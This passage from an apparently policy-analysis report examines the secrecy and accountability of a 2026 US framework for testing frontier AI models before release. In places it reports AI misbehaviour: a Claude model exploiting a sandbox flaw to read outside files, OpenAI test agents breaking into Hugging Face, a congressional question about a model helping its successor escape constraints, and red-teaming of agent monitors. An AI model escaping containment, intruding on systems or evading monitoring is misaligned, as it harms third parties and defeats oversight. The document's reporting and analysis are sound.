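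However, a trade secret has to be the company's own. The government decides which risks matter and where to set the threshold, so neither can be a developer's trade secret. The government does not claim Exemption 4 for the framework in its own index, which fits this reasoning. Where a method or result contains a company's information, officials can redact it. Secrecy can also protect a commercial interest that deserves no protection. A company that has read the framework has an advantage over a rival that has not, until officials publish it.

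**Sharing more in private.** People admit mistakes more readily when the admission will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In the best-known example, pilots and air traffic controllers have since 1976 filed well over a million reports of errors and near misses with a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A US federal appeals court gave weight to the same reasoning in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that an industry institute had given it voluntarily and in confidence.

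This may be the strongest argument for secrecy in a voluntary system, where a company that dislikes the exposure can stop cooperating. It justifies keeping private a developer's disclosures and any test methods or items it contributes. A company might also speak more frankly in private about where a threshold should fall. But in both examples, confidentiality protects what people report, not the reporting rules. NASA explains publicly how its system works and publishes the reports after removing the names.

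Hiding the rules may even reduce sharing. According to Semafor, some in the industry feared that companies that missed the August briefing would stay away from a review they knew too little about. A promise of confidentiality is more useful to a company that can read it before handing over a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the two groups behind the open letter, raised a related objection in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026): "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

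### What a score means without the criteria

Some of what officials withhold would be useless to cheats and attackers but matters a great deal to anyone who wants to interpret a result. The number of tasks is a good example. Suppose Osprey solves half the tasks in a benchmark. If there were 100 tasks, the score has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

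Suppose officials treat a model as covered if it can solve at least 45% of such tasks. Osprey's score is only one standard error above that threshold. A model whose true ability was exactly 45% would score 50% or more nearly one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that Osprey is clearly over the threshold. The same score would leave almost no doubt if there were 2,500 tasks, which would reduce the standard error to one point, or if there were still 100 tasks but the threshold were 20%.

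An outsider who learned only that Osprey was covered could not tell these cases apart. Even learning the score would not help unless they also knew the number of tasks and the threshold. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If many of them depend on the same skill, as the steps of a single cyber-attack often do, the true uncertainty is larger.

UK AISI published the number of attempts behind its results, so readers can judge how uncertain they are. Mythos finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which means its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The newer version finished it in 6 of 10, which could be a real improvement or partly luck. The NSA could publish the number of tasks in its benchmark without giving a developer anything to train on.

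### The precedent of the bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve has argued for years about how much of a test to hide from the companies that take it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required it to test whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed publishes an imaginary scenario in which, for example, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices collapse. It then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses on loans and investments, and publishes each bank's results. Since 2020, the Fed has also used the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses.

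For a long time, the Fed did not disclose its stress-test models in full, mainly because it worried that banks would game them. A bank that knew the equations could move its money into assets whose risk the models underestimated, and so pass more easily without becoming safer. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models instead of developing their own, which would leave the whole banking system exposed to the same errors. In 2019 it began to publish more about how the models worked, including the losses they predicted for sample groups of loans, but it still did not publish the complete models.

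The banks objected that they could not plan for a requirement that changed from year to year for reasons they could not see. In December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They argued that the models and scenarios effectively set binding capital requirements, so the Fed had to publish them for comment before using them. The day before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would seek comments on changes of this kind, citing developments in administrative law. In October 2025 it proposed to disclose its models and take public comments on both the models and the scenarios. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and its former head of bank supervision, dissented, partly because he expected disclosure to make the tests easier to game.

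Research supports both secrecy and disclosure. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines an earlier test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which used a model their regulator had written into a public rule. The regulator left the model's estimates unchanged for years, and the test failed to detect the risks that ruined both companies in 2008. Publication did not force this neglect, but a model is more likely to become outdated if officials can change it only through a formal rule. Frontier AI's abilities change within months, so this is a serious argument against fixing the test items in a rule.

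*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulator and a bank to show that secrecy deters gaming but can also deter good investments. A bank that does not know which loans will count against it may turn down a sound one. Northfield could likewise delay a harmless model or weaken a useful ability because it does not know where a secret threshold lies.

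The precedent of the Fed's stress tests only partly supports the White House's case for secrecy. Even at its most secretive, the Fed published the scenario, the minimum capital ratios and each bank's result, and anyone could read the statute behind the tests. It hid only part of the method, and it hid that part from the banks because they could game it. Under the 2026 framework, the threshold and the results are also secret, and some of the companies under review have read a procedure that the public cannot. The banks could also sue, because the test imposed a binding requirement on them. A developer in a voluntary review would have trouble suing, so the lawsuit over the framework has come from an advocacy group that has no model to release.

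## What insiders know and outsiders do not

The framework is seven pages long, and nearly everyone known to have seen it works for the government or one of a few large companies. Being an expert or holding public office is not enough to get a copy. Josh Becker, a California state senator who represents part of Silicon Valley, told the court in Protect Democracy's lawsuit that no member of the state's legislature was allowed to read it (*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, 2026).

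### Who knows what

The table shows the most that each group is likely to know about the American review. "Leaks" are the accounts that unnamed sources gave reporters after the August briefings. "Disclosures" are what officials, developers and partners choose to make public.

| Group | Criteria | Results | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies and others running the review | Benchmark, threshold and framework | Those of every model they test | All |
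| Developers taking part | The framework, but perhaps not the threshold | Their own, if officials share them | Partners for their own models, and the companies they met in August |
| Trusted partners | What officials or developers tell them | What they find when they use the model | Perhaps one another |
| Developers left out | Leaks | Disclosures | Disclosures and leaks |
| Independent evaluators | Leaks | Their own tests, and disclosures | Disclosures and leaks |
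| Congress | Leaks, and any classified briefings | Disclosures, and any classified briefings | Disclosures, leaks and any classified briefings |
| State legislators | Leaks | Disclosures | Disclosures and leaks |
| Investors | Leaks, and what their own companies tell them | Disclosures, and what their own companies tell them | The same |
| The public | Leaks | Disclosures | Disclosures and leaks |

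Even the agencies lack some information, because they can only test the models they receive. The fictitious developer Northfield knows in December that Osprey can break into company networks, but the NSA does not know this until Northfield tells it.

A company that attended the August meeting knows the procedure but may not know how its own model did. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes an article by Merve Hickok in Tech Policy Press, the nonprofit news site that Hendrix edits, which points out that the people who build a model may never learn its score if they lack a security clearance. A few cleared employees at Northfield could then know that Osprey is over the threshold, while its engineers don't know what to fix.

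Trusted partners know that someone chose them, but they may not know why or who else is on the list. ONCD's index of withheld records includes 28 messages that identified partners to developers and none addressed to the partners.

Independent evaluators can test a model if its developer lets them, and they may learn more about its behaviour than an official who only reads a score. But they cannot compare their results with the government's, so they cannot tell whether they missed something the NSA caught.

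Congress knows little. When Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 30 June about the reported halt to CAISI's publications, his office cited *The Wall Street Journal* as its source. Members of the intelligence committees can receive classified briefings and may know more, but they could not repeat it in public.

Access varies more among investors than within any other group. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 with its own researchers and could raise the result directly with the Treasury Secretary. Tom Chavez, who co-founded a San Francisco studio that creates and funds AI start-ups, has no such access. He told the court in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) that in more than 25 years he had never before had to invest in a sector whose federal framework only the government and undisclosed participants could read.

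Everyone else depends on journalists, who have not seen the text either. Hendrix wrote that coverage of the review rests on officials' descriptions, anonymous sources and inference. Tech Policy Press had covered classified programmes before, but never one in which a few private companies could read unclassified rules that the public could not. ONCD has since claimed that the framework is classified, which would make the case less unusual but would give reporters nothing more to check.

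### What stopped at CAISI in June

Until June, CAISI was the part of the American system most likely to publish what it found. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed EO 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

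People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A week earlier, OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, had called for a stronger CAISI.

*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the senator asked that CAISI be able to publish "to the extent possible". One of his reasons was that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. He did not object to the NSA's part in the review.

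Seventeen days later, NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The full 21-page report, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, has appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistics. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. NIST's list of CAISI publications also has an entry on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August.

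*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, is therefore too broad in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST's list has no report since June devoted to an American model. The pause may have covered only American models from the start, or officials may have relaxed it in July for Chinese ones. Nobody appears to have published the instruction, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

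By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Its remit still includes voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Reuters added that the centre plays a role in the framework for testing models before release. EO 14409 does not mention the centre, but if the centre does have a role, some of its staff probably know a good deal about the framework.

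The centre still consults the public about how to test models in general. In November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone trying to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, and anyone can comment on it until 22 February 2027. This is far more consultation than outsiders have had on the framework, but a measurement guide does not settle which results should delay a release.

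### Chinese models in detail, American models in outline

The imbalance in CAISI's publications predates the June pause. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and those it had published included several of DeepSeek models and one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's list includes only one pre-release test of an American model, which the American and British institutes ran jointly under Biden.

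NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the difference between what insiders and outsiders know within a single document. It reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running its own code on the target.

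The text gives the American results mostly as averages for "the most cyber-capable" models. With their safeguards switched off, these models averaged 28.5 steps in The Last Ones and ran their own code in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. By then, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but the text does not name them. So CAISI did publish some results for American models in July, as a comparison for a Chinese model.

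CAISI has good reasons to treat Chinese and American developers differently. Chinese developers had released these models or were about to, so CAISI could test them without promising anyone confidentiality. American developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily and could stop if the results embarrassed them. Assessing foreign systems is also part of the centre's job.

Even so, the selection gives the public a lopsided picture. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3 all found that the Chinese models trailed American ones, which may well be right. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at about eight months. But someone deciding whether to trust an American model needs to know how dangerous it is, and learning that it beats a weaker model doesn't help much. CAISI is also tasked with promoting American technology abroad, which is another reason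 for it to publish its less flattering results too.

### What developers disclose about government tests

Developers could close part of this gap themselves. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares how easily outsiders can verify system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reader interested in a government test would look for who ran it, how long it took and what the results were.

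From OpenAI's most recent disclosures, outsiders know that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and that any testing between the limited release and the public launch took less than two weeks. But NIST's list has no report that would show which problems CAISI found.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government for GPT-6 Astra and that officials had asked for no changes. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports his answer and expresses doubt that the government's testers understand what is going on. Brockman's answer is useful, but without the testing criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the model posed little danger, its safeguards were good enough or the testers overlooked something.

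OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that new training techniques made the model much harder to jailbreak, and cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence. "External" testers can be government laboratories, contractors or academic groups, which differ greatly in their independence and their knowledge of real attacks.

Anthropic has given more detail about at least one awkward finding. It disclosed in the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. The card's summary does not name the partner. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it "for transparency", so readers have Anthropic's judgement of how serious it was but not the partner's.

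UK AISI could not give a second opinion on Mythos 5.1 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute the model, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after a security incident, which could explain the decision, but eWeek left the reason open. The decision matters beyond Britain because UK AISI's published scores are some of the best evidence Americans have about American models.

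Google has also disclosed little. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named UK AISI among the bodies that had received early access, but the announcement included no findings from the institute.

Governments and developers have published more than this. In December 2024, the American and British institutes issued a joint report on their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The American institute had used 40 public cybersecurity tasks, and o1 solved 45% of them, while the best of the comparison models solved 35%. The report did not establish whether o1 was safe to release, but another laboratory could have run the same tasks and disputed the result.

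### How open the developers are in general

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, is the best-known measure of how much AI developers disclose. Its 2025 edition used 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses particular facts about how it built its main model, what the model can do, what risks it poses and how people use it.

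The 13 companies in that edition averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Five of the largest developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. The drop overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers also revised the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

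The index measures what companies disclose, so it cannot show how much the NSA is hiding. A developer could score well on it and still release a dangerous model. But the low average matters for the American review. Outsiders who cannot see a government's results would need good information from the developer instead, and the typical developer does not provide it on most subjects.

Two episodes from 2026 show that much greater openness is possible, even about embarrassing matters. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August, both OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published reports on the break-in, so readers could compare the company's account with one by outsiders.

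METR published a second report in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI had given two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. It allowed METR to publish a critical report, even though describing how a company monitors its agents could help an agent or an intruder avoid detection. That risk is at least as good a reason for secrecy as the White House has for its framework.

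Both episodes depended on OpenAI's consent, and a company can choose which outsiders it lets in and when. They are better evidence that publication is feasible than that developers will regularly agree to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study of how companies respond to outside evaluations, relied on publicly available evidence. Researchers can study a company's response only when both the response and the finding that prompted it are public.

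### Effects on rivals and investors

The clearest harm in the court papers fell on Legion LegalTech, a small California company whose software drafts documents for lawyers. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), its founder describes learning of the June directive against Anthropic only when Fable 5 stopped working mid-project. Two of Legion's engineers had been using the model, and Rothrock had four large projects under way. The company went without the model for 18 days. Legion sued the government on 23 June. Officials withdrew the directive a week later, and Legion then dropped the case.

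Rothrock did not quantify the loss. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable, so its customers were mostly unaffected. The directive itself, rather than secrecy, also caused the damage, and it did so before officials had finished the framework. Publishing the criteria would not have kept Fable running, but Legion might have learned from them not to rely on it.

Most of what Rothrock attributes to secrecy is uncertainty about the future. Legion tunes its software to a particular model, so changing models sets development back by weeks. Rothrock has had to consider moving engineers from new products to backup systems in case another model disappears. All of Legion's developers except Rothrock are in Canada, and the June directive barred all foreign nationals, so the company cannot tell whether the framework would affect whom it can employ. These worries are sensible, but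 Rothrock did not claim that Legion had already moved engineers or lost a customer because of them.

Chavez makes the broader claim that secret rules favour established companies and discourage investment in new ones. He wrote that the June suspension had "hampered" product planning at the companies his studio backs. He also argued that founders can work with strict rules if they can read them, and that published privacy laws had created business for some of his companies. But he gave no example of an investment that fell through. In the same declaration, he wrote that his studio was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third, so secrecy had not stopped those decisions, though it may have made them harder.

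The group behind the September open letter similarly argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, Stan reported. Most start-ups would probably gain little from reading the framework, because they build on other companies' models and will never submit one of their own. A developer that is close to the frontier but was not invited in August would gain much more. It would face the same decisions as Northfield, but its competitors would have read the text and it would not.

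The choice of trusted partners could affect many more businesses. In June, about 100 organizations got Mythos 5 back before everyone else, and officials did not publish the list. A security firm with early access can find flaws in its customers' systems before a rival has tried the model. Rothrock doesn't know whether any of Legion's competitors were on the list and has no way to apply. Anyone left off the list is at a disadvantage, but outsiders can't measure it without knowing who was included.

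The same gap makes favouritism impossible to rule out. Hendrix wanted Tech Policy Press to investigate whether access had gone to government insiders or benefactors, but could not pursue the story without the partners' names and the selection criteria. He did not claim that favouritism had occurred, but he could show that the missing information had hindered reporting. It also hurts honest officials, who cannot prove that they chose the partners fairly.

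All these witnesses supported Protect Democracy's side of the case, and the group had good reason to choose people with a grievance. The witnesses gave their declarations under oath, and each said that no party had paid for their testimony. The declarations are good evidence of what the witnesses experienced, but weaker evidence of what will happen to the whole AI industry.

### Effects on state lawmaking

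Becker argued that legislators could not decide whether to copy the federal framework, add to it or depart from it if they could not read it. They were already considering California's Senate Bill 813, which would set up a commission to designate independent organizations that verify the safety of AI systems. Participation would be voluntary for developers. Some of the bill's standards could cover cybersecurity and models that act on their own, which the federal framework might also cover.

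The secrecy was more troublesome because federal officials had suggested that federal law might override state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but Becker said the Justice Department had since intervened in a lawsuit over another state's AI statute. A state legislator therefore had to worry that a bill might conflict with a policy whose contents were unknown.

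Becker showed that California wrote its bill without this information, but did not show that this made the bill worse. Both schemes are officially voluntary, so a developer could probably follow both, though some testing would be duplicated. The lawsuit also came too late to affect the votes, because Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and California's legislature normally finishes voting on bills by 31 August in even-numbered years. Becker had foreseen this and argued that the text would still be useful when officials put any new law into effect and legislators considered whether to amend it.

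## Accountability: who must answer to whom

Accountability requires more than information. Even if Becker had been able to read the framework, he could not have made the NSA explain why it put the threshold where it did. Scholars most often cite the definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a committee or a single boss. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them every time.

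Accountability means having to justify one's conduct to somebody who can judge it. People often confuse it with transparency, responsibility or control, each of which can exist without it. If the fictitious developer Northfield published every test result for its model Osprey and then ignored all questions about them, it would be transparent. An NSA tester who takes great care over work that nobody will ever check is acting responsibly. If the White House ordered the NSA to raise the threshold without asking how the agency had used the old one, it would be exercising control.

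Accountability can also exist in secret. Suppose the Senate Intelligence Committee questions the NSA Director behind closed doors, decides that the threshold was careless and cuts the programme's budget. This meets every part of Bovens's definition, even though the public learns nothing. A closed evaluation can therefore be accountable, but it has fewer forums, so its accountability depends more on how well each one works.

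### The evaluator and the developer as actors

When the government acts, it is hard to say exactly who should answer for it. EO 14409 assigns the threshold to the NSA Director and the design of the framework to three departments, but it assigns no one the government's part in choosing trusted partners. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is difficult to blame any of them for it. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which five Democratic senators signed on 3 August, went to six officials but not to the NSA Director. It asked which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risk.

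The evaluators answer mostly to their department heads and the president, who can dismiss them. They have no clear duty to explain a finding to the developer. Anyone holding them to account also needs a standard to judge them by, and the order does not specify what finding would justify a delay, so even a well-informed committee would struggle to show that officials had made the wrong decision about one.

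When the developer is the actor, the government's testers are one of its forums. Northfield has no legal duty to answer to them. Once it hands over Osprey, though, they can question its staff, check its claims and reach a judgement, and Anthropic's experience in June suggests that consequences can follow. This improves on a system in which only Northfield's own employees examined the model, but the testers may judge Northfield against a standard it has never seen.

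Each side can also shift responsibility to the other. If a model did serious harm after government testing, the company could cite the tests and the officials could cite the company's freedom to choose.

### What each forum can do

| Forum | What it can see | What it can ask | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | What the parties file, including secret papers for the judge alone | Whether officials had legal authority and used it properly | Orders that stop or undo an action |
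| Intelligence committees | Classified briefings and documents | Anything, in closed session | Budget limits and new laws, with the rest of Congress |
| Other members of Congress | Public records and leaks; committees can subpoena more | Anything, but a minority cannot compel an answer | Hearings and new laws, if a majority agrees |
| Inspectors general | Most of their own agency's records | How staff did their work | Recommendations and reports to Congress |
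| Press | Public records and leaks | Anything, but nobody has to answer | Bad publicity |
| Professional peers | Released models and whatever the tester shares | Whether the method supports the result | Loss of professional standing |

### Legion LegalTech goes to court

Legion LegalTech's suit over the June directive is the best evidence so far on whether an affected customer can get a court to review such a directive. On 23 June, eleven days after the directive, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set it aside. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion also planned to ask for an order suspending the directive during the case. Anthropic did not join the suit.

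Legion first had to show that the government had caused its loss, because Anthropic, not the government, had switched the model off. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement. This is a good argument because in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) the Supreme Court let ranchers sue over a government opinion that harmed them only through its "determinative or coercive effect" on another agency. Legion could also point to a definite loss, since it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

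The next obstacle was the export control statute, which exempts these controls from most court review. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute, partly because no existing export classification covered cloud access to a model. Courts have sometimes heard such arguments. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could still consider whether officials had plainly exceeded their powers, despite a similar exemption in an earlier export law.

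The claim had some substance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department had probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

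Legion would also have had trouble with the evidence. The government had not published the directive, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* allows it to submit classified information in an export case to the judge alone. Legion's lawyers might therefore have had to argue against reasons they could not read.

The court never had to decide any of this, because the department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case "was never just about Legion". Judges can sometimes continue with a dispute that is likely to recur but always ends too soon for a ruling, but a small company that has its model back has little reason to pay lawyers to argue for that.

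A customer can therefore take a case to court, but officials can end it by reversing their decision before a judge rules. OpenAI's customers would have had even less basis for a lawsuit while they waited for GPT-5.6, because they had no directive to challenge and OpenAI presented the limits as its own choice.

Developers have done better in court, at least over public penalties. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing the government (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But in a separate case, a divided appeals panel later allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. The company has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic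 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

Anthropic could show the judge a published label and officials' own public statements. A developer that had received only a phone call about its next model would have much weaker evidence. The one case about the review itself that still appears to be open, Protect Democracy's, concerns access to documents, so a win for the group would not settle whether the review is lawful.

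### Congress asks without being able to insist

The intelligence committees are formally the strongest forum because their members can see the benchmark. The law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although officials could argue that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity. The House committee held a hearing on AI companies in July, but its subject was foreign spying. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told members that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology.

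Closed oversight has left few public traces. In June, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate committee, said that NSA Director Joshua Rudd had told him that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If Warner's account is right, the Director has briefed at least one overseer on alarming results. Yet Warner also signed the August letter asking who was responsible for judging models and by what standards. He may not have known the answers, or he may have wanted officials to give them in public.

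That letter is a good example of what questioning should look like. The U.S. Senate letter asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a secret annex if necessary. The senators wanted to know:

- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- what notice, rebuttal and appeal a developer gets
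- how officials record changes they ask a developer to make, including informal requests backed by the prospect of a penalty

No public reply appears to exist. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators were still asking in October about the companies' influence on the framework.

Republicans have pressed the White House too. Senator Todd Young called for more oversight in September, warning of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electricity grids. Senator Mike Rounds joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in a letter to Clayton and Kratsios, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. These appeals are more about what the government should do next than about how it has run the review.

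House Democrats have questioned developers in much the same way. In August, they sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

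This will change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a planned inquiry into Lutnick and the Commerce Department, though it concerns Nvidia rather than model testing. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats also plan to investigate AI companies after models carried out hacks during tests. A subpoena would not guarantee an answer, because the White House could claim executive privilege and fight for months in court. Still, a committee could then call the officials who wrote the framework, which no letter has achieved.

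### Inspectors general, reporters and peers

The NSA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security each have an inspector general. The inspectors general have cleared staff who can read secret files and interview the testers. They could check whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every developer without publishing the threshold. They cannot overturn a decision, but they report to Congress as well as to the agency's head.

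No inspector general appears to have published a review of the benchmark, the framework or the June directive. Six months is a short time for such work, so an audit may be under way. The Office of the National Cyber Director falls outside their coverage because it belongs to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. Inspectors general also lack job security. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued.

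Reporters have done more than any other forum to bring the review to public attention. Other forums depend on their work, and both the Office of Senator Budd and Protect Democracy relied on news stories when they challenged the White House. But officials face few consequences for ignoring reporters.

Professional peers have been most useful where a developer invited them in, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 agent transcripts, and OpenAI announced fixes, including tighter limits on its test systems' internet access. This was weaker accountability than an inquiry the company could not refuse, but it gave other specialists something to check.

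The NSA's benchmark has had no public scrutiny of this kind. Its natural peer reviewers are other government laboratories, but the June directive cut off one of the best, UK AISI, from Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that UK AISI was still evaluating the models when it lost access.

### The NSA Director's double role

On the usual reading of EO 14409, the Director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors.

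The two jobs check each other when different people do them. If a committee had set the threshold at 45% of the benchmark's tasks, a Director who wanted to hold back a model that scored 43% would have to ask the committee to change it. A Director who holds both jobs can adjust the threshold after seeing the score, and the public would not know, because both numbers are secret. The Director could do this in good faith, since someone already worried about a model will easily find reasons why the old threshold was too high.

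Defenders of the arrangement can reply that few people have both the clearance and the skill to judge a hacking benchmark, and many of them work for the NSA. A second body would either borrow the agency's staff or know less than they do. It would also take time, and the review lasts at most 30 days. The order also requires the Director to consult other officials, any of whom could notice if a threshold moved.

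The Federation names several federally funded research centres that already have cleared experts and secure facilities, which weakens the scarcity argument. Speed is a good reason to let the Director decide first, but it does not justify barring later review, because an inspector general could examine a sample of rulings every six months without delaying any model. Consultation is a safeguard, but the officials consulted have no veto and work for the same president as the Director.

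Many American agencies combine the jobs of writing rules and deciding cases under them. They normally publish the rules, give reasons for each decision and face appeals, but the NSA Director does not have to do any of this for a model review.

### Two mistakes

Suppose first that the testers pass a dangerous model. Osprey solves 40% of the tasks, below the 45% threshold, but only because the testers' agent program ran out of tokens. With a larger token budget, Osprey would have solved 60%. The Director rules that Osprey is not covered, Northfield releases it, and two months later criminals use it to shut down a hospital.

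The hospital learns of the attack but perhaps not of Osprey's part in it, which may be visible only in Northfield's logs. It would have no reason to suspect that the government had tested the model. The testers might work out what went wrong, or they might never connect the attack with a score they recorded in January.

If the hospital did find out, it could sue Northfield. Suing the government would be much harder, because federal law generally protects officials' policy judgements from damages claims. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this protection to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified aircraft. The protection does not apply when officials break a specific, mandatory instruction. The Court allowed such a claim in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), in which a family alleged that regulators had licensed a polio vaccine without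 the test data their own rules required. To use this exception, the hospital would need to find such an instruction in a framework it is not allowed to read. The losses from the mistake would therefore fall on the hospital, its patients and possibly Northfield, but probably not on the evaluators.

Now suppose the testers delay a harmless model. Osprey solves 50% of the tasks, but many of those tasks resemble exercises in its training data, and it performs poorly on unfamiliar attacks. Officials ask Northfield to delay the model's release by six weeks.

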